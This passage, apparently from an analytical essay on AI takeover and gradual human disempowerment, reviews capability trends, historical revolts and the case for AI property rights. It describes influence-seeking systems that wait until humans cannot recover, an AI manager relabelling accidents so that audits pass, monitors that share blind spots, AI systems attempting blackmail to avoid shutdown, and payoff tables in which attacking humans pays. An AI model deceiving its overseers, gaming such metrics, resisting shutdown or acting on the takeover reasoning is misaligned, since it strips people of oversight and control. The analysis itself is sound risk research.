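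The authors agreed that they had not dealt with this objection well. They answered that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to handle it, which presumably has an upper limit. A very rapid rise in capability would leave society no time to adapt. They also thought people might still legally own the whole economy but find it harder and harder to get what they wanted, without any AI system seizing anything.

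They were less sure about the use of AI to control AI. They thought it depended on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and they did not think anyone yet knew how to make these methods work well enough. This is a significant concession, because if such methods do work, the defences improve along with the AI systems.

Carlsmith also expects the threshold to move. Systems that seek power will face better monitoring and defences than existed in 2021, some of them run by other AI systems, and a serious failure could prompt recalls, new laws or international bans. He notes that countries have held back from some useful technologies before, including nuclear power after its accidents. But he argues that learning from failures could fall short, because more capable systems can better predict which misconduct people will catch, so visible failures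 might become rarer while the underlying problem remained. Safe systems may also cost more or do less than risky ones, which would put the people who use them for defence at a disadvantage.

Another comment questioned Jenner and Treutlein's assumption that humanity must at some point reach a permanently safe state, since otherwise a takeover would happen eventually. That is correct if the yearly risk stays constant. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that a takeover ever happens is only about 10%, even though the risk never reaches zero. Jenner and Treutlein accepted this as a weakness in their post.

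### How fast capability has grown

The research organisation Epoch AI measures one side of this race, AI progress, by combining many tests into a single index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

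By the end of 2026, scores on the index had risen well above GPT-5's. Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores, lists GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, which is also a rise of about 14 points a year. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, so a score can later change by a few points.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a more concrete unit, the time human experts take to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records this time for each of more than a hundred software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half of the time. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which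 means about tenfold growth per year instead of about 3.3-fold.

A horizon of 16 hours means that a model succeeds half of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 hours, not that it can run an organisation unsupervised for that long. METR placed Claude Mythos Preview at or above 16 hours in spring 2026, but warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that. Later models may have much longer horizons that these tasks can't reliably measure.

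Most of this evidence concerns programming and mathematics. When Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up, its measures included its own index, METR's horizons and a composite of mathematics tests. Other skills may lag. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on a new test, based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. That ability matters a good deal to any group that has to build up know-how by itself.

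These scores don't measure how well a system can hide a plan for months, hold on to stolen resources or recover from human countermeasures, or how fast those countermeasures improve. The figures do support the first half of Jenner and Treutlein's argument, because they make it hard to believe that AI will stay "somewhat superhuman" for long once it gets there. They don't show whether capability will outrun human defences, which is the second half, because the people defending themselves can use the same models.

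### Groups that began without standing

This view can also be tested against history, since several groups have taken power in places where they had little or no standing. In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used conquests in this way. He argued that Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean gained control of large regions with small forces and only a moderate lead in technology.

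Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had swept through the empire before he arrived. It probably killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a war over the succession. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, then fought alongside the Spaniards in large numbers. When an Inca army besieged Cusco in 1536, fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city with native help. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

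The 168 men therefore started a conquest that they could not have completed alone. Their own society also supplied them with ships, horses, steel and reinforcements. Grace's view would predict much of this. The Spaniards had no standing in Peru, but they had technology that their opponents lacked. AI systems in the exclusion scenario would be denied that advantage.

Egypt is a closer parallel because the people who took power there had been slaves of the rulers they replaced. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of young Turkic slaves and had them trained as cavalry. He died in November 1249 while a crusading army was advancing on Cairo. His best slave regiment helped to defeat the crusaders, but al-Salih's heir, Turanshah, began to promote his own followers over his father's officers. In May 1250 soldiers of the regiment murdered Turanshah. Former slave soldiers, known as mamluks,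 ruled Egypt until 1517.

By then the soldiers were no longer excluded in the way Grace's scenario describes. Owners normally freed mamluks when their training ended, and the sultan gave them pay, weapons and commands because he needed good soldiers loyal to him rather than to Egypt's powerful families. The case shows how owners can grant rights and positions gradually because each step is useful to them, but it doesn't show a group taking power without any rights or positions.

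The revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began among people who had far less. In 1791 around 500,000 enslaved people lived in the French colony, outnumbering free people by at least seven to one, and their work made it the largest sugar producer in the world. When they rose that August, the French Revolution had already divided the free population: royalists opposed republicans, and free people of colour were demanding equality with whites. Spain and Britain went to war with France in 1793, and Spain armed rebel leaders including Toussaint Louverture. French officials in the colony then abolished slavery, partly to win the rebels over, and Toussaint changed sides the next year. Napoleon sent an army in 1802, but yellow fever destroyed much of it and the British navy cut off its supplies. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

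Most slave revolts failed. Informers gave away Gabriel's planned rising in Virginia in 1800 and Denmark Vesey's in South Carolina in 1822 before either could begin. Haiti is the only case in which a slave revolt founded a lasting independent state. Pizarro, the mamluks and Toussaint are examples chosen from the successes, so they show that such takeovers can happen but not how often to expect them.

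### What separated success from failure

Two revolts that did reach the stage of open fighting make a useful comparison with the successes:

| Case | Arms | Dependence on the group's work | Cohesion | Divisions among those in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1532 | Steel, horses, a few guns | None | One small company under one commander | Recent civil war; resentful subject peoples |
| Egypt, 1250 | Full cavalry equipment | The sultan's best troops, in wartime | Trained and housed together from youth | New ruler at odds with his father's officers |
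| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Few at first; later supplies from Spain and France | Nearly all plantation labour, later most of the soldiers | Great numbers, but rival leaders | Factions among the free; war between three empires |
| Jamaica, 1760 (failed) | Muskets and powder seized from a fort | Most plantation labour | Strong within some groups, weak across the island | Few; the navy and free Black Maroons aided the colonists |
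| Virginia, 1831 (failed) | Mostly hand weapons | Farm labour, but only a few dozen rebels | A small group around Nat Turner | Few; militia scattered the rebels within two days |

Indispensable work alone did not decide these outcomes. Jamaica's planters depended on enslaved labour as heavily as Saint-Domingue's did, yet they put the revolt down. The successful groups all had or acquired proper weapons, and all of them faced opponents who were fighting one another. Those opponents often supplied the weapons, as in Saint-Domingue, where each side wanted the rebels as allies. Cohesion mattered most when the group was small or still had to keep its plans secret.

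AI systems in the exclusion scenario would have some of these advantages. Their work could become very hard to do without. A firm or state might give its systems authority or weapons to beat a rival, much as Spain armed Toussaint. Copies of one model might trust each other more readily than human conspirators do, though some might report the others, as informers did in Virginia and South Carolina. The systems would most clearly lack arms, but only for as long as people kept automated weapons and factories out of their control.

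The comparison is weakest on the effect of greater intelligence, which matters most to Jenner and Treutlein. The people who rebelled were about as intelligent as their rulers, so their victories can't show what greater intelligence achieves. They do show that an excluded group can sometimes win without being more intelligent than the group in power.

The motives may also differ. Enslaved people had every reason to want freedom and every right to it, while people disagree about whether AI systems will want power at all. Developers can test a copy of a system in thousands of staged situations before trusting it, or retrain it afterwards, which no slave owner could do. On the other hand, no group of rebels could copy itself in minutes or grow more capable every few months. But the rebels in Saint-Domingue could retreat to the mountains and grow their own food, whereas AI systems need electricity,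 chips and maintenance. As long as people provide all of these, a system that broke with its owner would have to find another supplier almost at once.

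## The view that humans could keep ownership and lose control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a failure that would be less visible than a revolt. In one half of his scenario, AI systems keep working for their owners and nobody seizes anything. The owners keep their titles and grow richer, but society moves towards goals that nobody chose.

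Christiano starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than effective control over resources. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it helps far more with the goals that are easy to measure.

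Suppose a city rewards its police for reducing complaints. An AI system given that goal might prevent crime at first, then find it easier to hide failures or discourage people from complaining. The city can choose a better measure, and Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while. But as society grows more complex, people will need AI systems to design the corrections too, and those systems will also pursue something measurable. Informed people could disagree for years about whether anything had gone wrong.

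The other half of the scenario involves AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training for the reason Carlsmith gives about tests, so training can't easily separate it from one that simply does its job. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He finds it somewhat reassuring that developers change a system in small steps, because this might give it roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have them.

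Influence-seeking systems would at first make themselves useful. People could find and remove them only while people, or the monitoring software they relied on, could outthink them. Eventually society would depend so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and from then on the systems would no longer gain by behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start a chain of failures. Or there would be no dramatic event, and military leaders would give an order and find that it had no effect.

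This sudden failure requires systems that seek influence, the step Thorstad questions. The economist Robin Hanson has disputed the claim that cleverer agents take more from the people who hire them. The slow failure requires only that people reward what they can measure.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose control slowly even if every AI system does what its user asks. People steer economies, cultures and states through actions such as voting, striking or boycotting a firm. But Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people mainly because they depend on people's work, and that this dependence would fade as AI systems took over the work.

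In the United States, labour income has been about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Most people's spending depends on their pay, and firms make what people will buy. If AI systems do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the systems, and most people's spending falls unless they own shares or the state supports them. Excluded AI systems would have no money of their own, but the firms that used them would buy chips, electricity and data centres, and the systems might choose what to buy and from whom.

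This could happen without any firm wanting it. A firm that makes a person approve every decision loses business to a faster rival. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing and pay no social security contributions for the copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train. People who expect machines to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which would leave fewer people able to supervise the machines. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before machines can do every task, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

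Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas and customs needed people to pass them on. Harmful ideas could spread, but an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and share material could keep such an idea going without a human community.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other firms. Kulveit and colleagues attribute some of this persistence to how easily machines reproduce the pattern. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so people and machines spread the idea together,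 and the harm was slight.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police who turn up for work, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their own families. A state that taxed the profits of AI firms and policed its streets with machines would need much less cooperation from its people. It could still hold elections, but its leaders would lose less by ignoring the voters.

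### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues support this part of the argument with the example of "rentier states", which get more of their income from sources such as oil than from taxing their citizens. Citizens who pay no tax tend to engage less in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI firms supplied most of a state's revenue, its rulers would be in a similar position.

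Norway is a counterexample. It was a well-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is. So revenue that doesn't depend on citizens doesn't necessarily undo existing institutions. The countries with the most advanced AI industries also had their institutions before AI revenue arrived.

The comparison with oil states is also too mild in one respect. Oil money can pay soldiers and clerks, but oil can't do their jobs, so the ruler still needs many people to obey him. AI systems might both bring in the money and do the jobs. But oil revenue strengthens whoever controls the government, so a state that came to resemble an oil state would leave power with a few people rather than with AI systems.

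### How a loss in one area spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the three institutions could correct one another can also transmit harm. The state can regulate firms and public opinion can restrain the state, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking. An automated firm could likewise spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, obtain looser rules, automate further and have more to spend the next year.

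A remedy in one area can also worsen problems in another. Suppose automation destroys most jobs and the state responds by paying everyone an income from taxes on AI firms. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue, so they have less bargaining power if the government stops doing what they want. Giving the state power to protect people from manipulative AI content creates a similar risk, since it lets the government decide what people may read and hear.

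Kulveit and colleagues describe the direction of these effects but don't estimate their size, so it's hard to say how fast humans would lose power or how much they would lose. A reader on the forum where Kulveit and colleagues presented the paper also wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The loops could run the other way too. Voters who lost their jobs might elect a government that taxed automation heavily, which would slow automation and leave firms with less money for lobbying.

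### Whether owning the machines is enough

All this might matter less if people kept owning the AI systems. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will stay important in a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). Even a very rich economy has limited resources to allocate, and talent is currently hard to buy with money, which AI labour could change.

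*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries. The capital aristocrats understood was land, but the new fortunes came from factories and railways. Aristocrats also had few chances to invest in the new firms that produced most of the growth, because many of these firms started small and grew on their own profits.

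Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong disputed its historical argument. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived. Both could be right, since a family can stay rich while its share of a growing economy shrinks. Another reader noted that many aristocrats profited from industry and that they had no shared commitment to defending the power of their class. Owners of AI systems might behave the same way.

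The comparison has a larger weakness when applied to the exclusion scenario, because industrialists overtook landowners by owning factories, and excluded AI systems can own nothing. Millidge's argument from arithmetic has the same weakness. If existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they hold 0.99ⁿ of the total after n rounds, or about half after 69 rounds. But the newcomers he has in mind are AI agents with their own capital.

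Another of Millidge's arguments does apply to systems that own nothing. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do and have less reason to pay attention, particularly if they hold shares in hundreds of companies. In practice, he argues, ownership protects them against the worst abuses but gives them little say over what the company does. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, and might coordinate better with one another. Humans could therefore become unable, in practice, to regain control while they still owned nearly everything.

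Human managers already know more than shareholders about the companies they run, however, and shareholders still earn good returns and sometimes dismiss chief executives. Owners can know less than managers without losing control, depending on what they can check.

### A shareholder who hears only good news

Suppose a woman owns 60% of a shipping company, enough to appoint and dismiss its board. She wants it to make money without running dangerous ships. One AI system manages the fleet, another audits the company, and a third advises her. All three report that profits are up by 8% and serious accidents have halved.

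The number of accidents has not changed, but the managing system now records many serious accidents as minor ones. Its developers trained it to reduce the number of serious accidents in the log, and relabelling them was the easiest way to do that, so it need not have any plan to deceive her. The auditor compares the annual report with the log and finds that they match. The adviser reads the report and the audit and tells her that the company is meeting her aims.

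Her title still works. She controls her income, since the dividends reach her bank account and she can spend them, so the good news about profits is true. The board would replace the managing system if she voted for it, but she has no reason to. Her title stops giving her control over safety at the step between the reports and her decision, because nothing that happens on the ships now affects what she decides.

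Neither using an AI manager nor using an AI auditor was enough to cause this. An auditor that inspected a few damaged ships would have found the problem. The number of checks matters less than whether they are independent. Suppose the auditor and the adviser would each miss a problem like this one time in ten. If they examine the company separately and miss problems for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If the adviser relies on the audit, or if both systems are copies of one model with the same blind spot, both will miss it one time in ten, and adding a fourth system with that blind spot would not help.

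Suppose an injured sailor writes to her and she orders the company to improve safety. The managing system answers that it has done so, and the next report has better figures. Unless she can check the ships, she can't tell whether her order had any effect. She could replace the system, but other developers may have trained theirs in the same way. She could sell her shares, but she would have to put the money into other companies with similar arrangements. Christiano expects investors who want to use their profits to affect the world to end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

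### Advice that owners can trust

The shareholder doesn't need to understand shipping if she has one capable adviser that tells her the truth, and she would pay well for one. Another LessWrong reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* thought people would probably keep most capital, barring violence, if developers found out how to align AI systems without making them less competitive. In Millidge's comparison, this would be as if aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

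*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that, although ordinary citizens could lose influence once their labour has little value, it is hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would lose theirs if their AI systems were aligned. It says Kulveit and colleagues give little argument that these leaders would.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because competition would remain. An honest adviser might tell the shareholder that removing the last human supervisors would make the company harder to control, but that her rivals would ruin her if she kept them. She could understand the danger and still remove them. A government considering slowing down would have the same worry about other states.

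Good advice therefore removes owners' ignorance but not the pressure to compete. Advisers might still help by negotiating agreements between rivals and checking that everyone kept them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests as fast as automated competitors act. It is uncertain whether well-informed owners could reach such agreements, but it would be easier for a dozen large firms and two or three governments than for billions of small shareholders.

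The condition that the adviser deserves trust is harder to meet. The shareholder can test the adviser on questions whose answers she will learn soon, such as next month's freight prices. But a good record on those questions is weaker evidence that the adviser is right about whether the ships are safe or whether the company serves her long-term interests. If AI systems have goals that their owners don't share, as the argument for takeover supposes, an adviser could give accurate answers wherever the owner can check them and mislead her elsewhere.

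### Living among abler organisations

Grace's comparison with corporations also applies here, since many people already live well among firms and states more capable than they are. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* adds that owning far superior software doesn't generally disempower people, even when the software makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes.

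A navigation app, for example, chooses routes better than most drivers, yet drivers still control their journeys. The driver picks the destination and can see whether she has arrived. Software has mostly worked in areas where the user can judge the result this way, so its record is encouraging for those areas but is weaker evidence about tasks like the auditor's.

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the point about firms and states by arguing that these institutions have depended on people. States have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide, but even the worst needed people to work and fight, and could not last if they failed to support basic human needs. This is a good reason not to assume that the past record will continue after automation, but it is not evidence that things will go badly. Nobody has yet observed a society that does not need human labour, and laws, habits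 and elections might still restrain institutions in one.

### How society might respond

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most detailed criticism of gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), where he argues that they treat people as onlookers. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and have often done so when technology threatened their livelihoods.

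His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike, and protesters went on hunger strike against AI development. He thinks society could split between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. He also thinks countries would diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He doubts that all of them would end up with the same "global and permanent" disempowerment.

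Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to change how people develop or govern it. Predicting disempowerment could therefore lead people to prevent it.

The criticism is fair about emphasis but slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do consider regulation, redistribution and protest, and argue that these could fail or shift the problem elsewhere. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be badly aimed. He also thinks that states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička's own examples are mixed, since he notes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. He also concedes that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising might entrench the existing order for decades.

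Timing probably matters more than either side acknowledges. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because studios could not easily replace them. A strike has little force if machines can already do the strikers' work, and a street protest has less if machines also do the policing. Resistance would work best while institutions still needed people, but the harm would also be hardest to see then.

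### Who would hold power

If people lose control in this way, it could end up with a few owners, with AI systems or with nobody. To tell these outcomes apart, we could imagine that the people with legal authority over a large group of AI systems order a shutdown.

If the systems stop, those people still hold power, however little everyone else has. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* regards this as a risk if citizens' labour loses its economic value, with power passing to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. Ownership might also become more concentrated. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, partly because big funds can hire better managers. Over 35 years, a fortune growing at 7% a year almost doubles relative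 to one growing at 5%. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that existing inequality would instead persist without growing, because everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return.

If the systems ignore the order or find a way around it, they hold power even though they own nothing. Christiano's influence-seekers would end up in this position, and only this outcome is a takeover.

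People might also keep running AI systems that would obey an order to stop, because each owner would expect rivals to keep theirs running and each government would fear falling behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues cite a version of this by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they are faster, until they form a closed network that no longer needs human workers or customers. People would then have lost control without any AI system trying to gain it, and a search for disloyal systems would find none. Critch has separately given a personal estimate of 50% for the chance that humanity will gradually cede control and die out, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040.

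## The view that denying rights gives AI systems a reason to take power

Grace expected a lack of property and rights to keep AI systems weak. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this lack would also give them a reason to take power. An AI system that cannot own anything or make binding agreements has no lawful way to pursue goals its owner does not share. It can also expect the owner to delete or retrain it on discovering those goals, so it loses little by rebelling. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving such systems the basic private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm.

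Their argument concerns systems of "moderate power", whose abilities fall within a wide range around human level. People can reliably control systems below that range, while systems above it could reliably overpower humanity. Grace's somewhat superhuman systems fall within the range, but that does not settle whether they would have any real chance in a conflict.

### The game without rights

An AI system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than one with an overlap of 80%, so the owner has good reason to replace it. Meanwhile, the system can't use spare time or its own money to pursue its goals, because the owner has a claim to all of its time and earnings. If the system resisted, police and courts would support the owner.

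Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack is anything that keeps the AI systems from pursuing their goals, including shutdown and retraining. An AI attack is anything that does the same to people. Each side would try to make its attack permanent, since a surviving opponent could strike back. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the AI systems and the second is the payoff to humans.

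| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring the humans. If humans ignore the AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. Attacking is better for the AI systems in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

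Only the order of the payoffs matters here. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some resources, that attacking is better than only defending, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

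The most doubtful number in the exclusion scenario is the 1,000 that AI systems get by fighting back. A system without money, weapons or allies might have almost no chance against an owner supported by the state. If it would gain nothing by resisting, it has no reason to resist in the game. The model therefore applies to excluded systems only once they have some prospect of winning.

The view also requires AI systems to have goals that a shutdown would frustrate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. They did so only under particular test conditions, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be.

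Threatening the systems with punishment wouldn't help, according to Salib and Goldstein, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed would not be enough

A milder reform would forbid people to delete AI systems or change their goals needlessly, while still letting owners take all of their work. Salib and Goldstein model it by replacing the human attack with exploitation, and by giving the AI systems a choice between attacking and obeying:

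| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This keeps the peace only while humans continue to exploit the systems. Humans do better by exploiting them whatever the systems do, and exploited systems get 1,500 by obeying but only 1,000 by attacking. If humans became kinder and left the systems alone, the systems would get more by attacking.

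The result also depends on the exact payoffs. The systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the systems to ignoring them, so the two sides must have more than 4,000 to share. In the original game, a one-sided attack leaves 5,000. If it left 3,999, the two sides would still face a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy both.

The larger problem is that AI systems would have little reason to trust such a right. Everything the right gave them would come at humans' expense, so humans would gain by taking it back. Humans who expected the systems to grow stronger would also have a reason to attack while humans were still stronger. A system that foresaw this would act as if the right did not protect it.

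### How trade changes the game

Contracts solve a prisoner's dilemma in which the buyer gains by taking the goods without paying and the seller gains by taking the money without delivering. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 from a completed sale, but a side that cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Once a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep their promises.

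Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce small agreements, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

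The other two rights, to hold property and to bring tort claims, make the contracts worth having. Without property rights, the owner or the state could take whatever a system earned. Without tort claims, people could threaten to destroy a system unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein would still withhold rights to self-improvement, copying and comprehensive privacy, because these could let AI systems gain strength quickly or in secret.

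Even within the model, trade does not guarantee peace. If one side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack first, so mutual attack and mutual trade are both stable outcomes. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while humans could still take everything the systems produce. Giving up some value they could have kept would be a believable sign that humans meant to cooperate.

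They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is stronger evidence, because trade in the Indian cities may have developed where Hindus and Muslims already got on.

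Salib and Goldstein's calculation leaves out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, for instance because trade might end before they arrive. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade has a probability *d* of being the last, a side can expect total gains of 3 ÷ *d*. Trading is better than attacking only if this total exceeds 5,000, which requires *d* to be below 0.06%. At 0.1%, the expected gains are 3,000, so attacking is better however long trade might continue.

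The model also gives a successful attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks. In reality, a side that had grown rich through trade would have more resources for fighting, and a richer opponent would have more to seize. An attack could therefore become more attractive to an AI system even after years of peaceful trade.

### Whether the gains from trade would last

The argument works only if people continue to have something to sell. They could sell land and machines, but only once. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely mainly on human labour, which could keep some value even if AI systems did every job better.

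They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage, because the work the accountant gives up to prepare the return is worth less than the work the lawyer would give up.

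AI systems can copy themselves, so they would not run short of time as a lawyer does, but they might run short of computer chips. People don't need advanced chips to live, so a system might hire them to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. If energy were the scarce resource, this argument for hiring people would fail, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

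Even when the supply of chips is limited, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living wage. Suppose running a maintenance robot for an hour uses chips that could earn $50 elsewhere, and the robot's other costs are negligible. An AI system would then pay a person up to $50 for the same work. If chips became so plentiful that the same computing earned only 50 cents, it would pay at most that, which might not cover the person's food.

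Salib and Goldstein reply that more capable systems could end shortages that threaten people, for example by developing fusion power, and would then be short of chips instead. But a system able to end an energy shortage could presumably also build more chip factories. Human labour could therefore stay valuable for longer than many people expect, but not valuable enough to prevent conflict.

### Property as a rule that protects every owner

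In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) argues that AI systems with property would leave human property alone even if human labour became worthless. If a group of AI systems took everything people owned, each system would have to worry that its own property might be taken next. The same fear would lead others to stop working and investing, so the group would have less to buy.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win any war that followed. He thinks they don't do this mainly because it would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also describes how the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized peasants' crops and abolished private trade between 1918 and 1921, with disastrous economic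 results.

The Russian case shows what happens when a state threatens nearly every owner, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a state robs one clearly marked group. Nazi Germany took the property of its Jewish citizens while most other German owners kept theirs. And if people no longer produced anything, robbing them would not directly reduce output, so their only protection would be other owners' fear that the same could happen to them.

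Assadi discusses three exceptions to his argument, including a single AI system so far ahead of everyone else that it doesn't need other owners. This would probably require AI to improve itself very rapidly. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether this happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress speeds up if the number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks it may be about 50% likely that the recent figure for AI is above 1. But a sudden surge would have to rely on existing chips and on data the systems generated themselves, so he puts the chance of one at 5–10%.

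Another exception is a group of AI systems that coordinate so well that they don't need property rules among themselves. Assadi expects AI systems to coordinate better than people but not perfectly. Even fully rational parties may be unable to prove their strength without giving away an advantage, or to guarantee that they will keep a promise. They could jointly build another AI system to enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a flaw in it. He adds that better-organised parties don't usually rob weaker ones. Amazon, for example, doesn't rob an ice-cream seller on a beach. But the seller is also protected by a state that neither of them controls, and humans might not have that protection if AI systems were in charge.

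The remaining exception is a rule that protects the property of AI systems and nobody else. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world into two groups don't lead to war, and he expects people and AI systems to form mixed alliances if the systems develop gradually. Denying rights to every AI system would make the division between them and people more likely to matter. Slavery had a similar effect in Haiti, where the country's first ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. This exception is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because the rule would be easy to state and, unlike the other two exceptions, would not require extraordinary abilities.

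Assadi also expects property rights to encourage better alignment. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building systems that chose to pay it back. This incentive is real but narrow, because a company could also recover its costs with a system that reliably handed over its wages but was dangerous in other ways.

### Openness about goals

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett emphasises that rights would also give AI systems less reason to hide goals of their own. If the law let a system earn money and spend it on those goals, the system could negotiate openly. An aligned system could give its income to the people it served, so Barnett thinks people would lose little from the policy if alignment turned out to be easy. He would combine rights with some controls on what AI systems can do.

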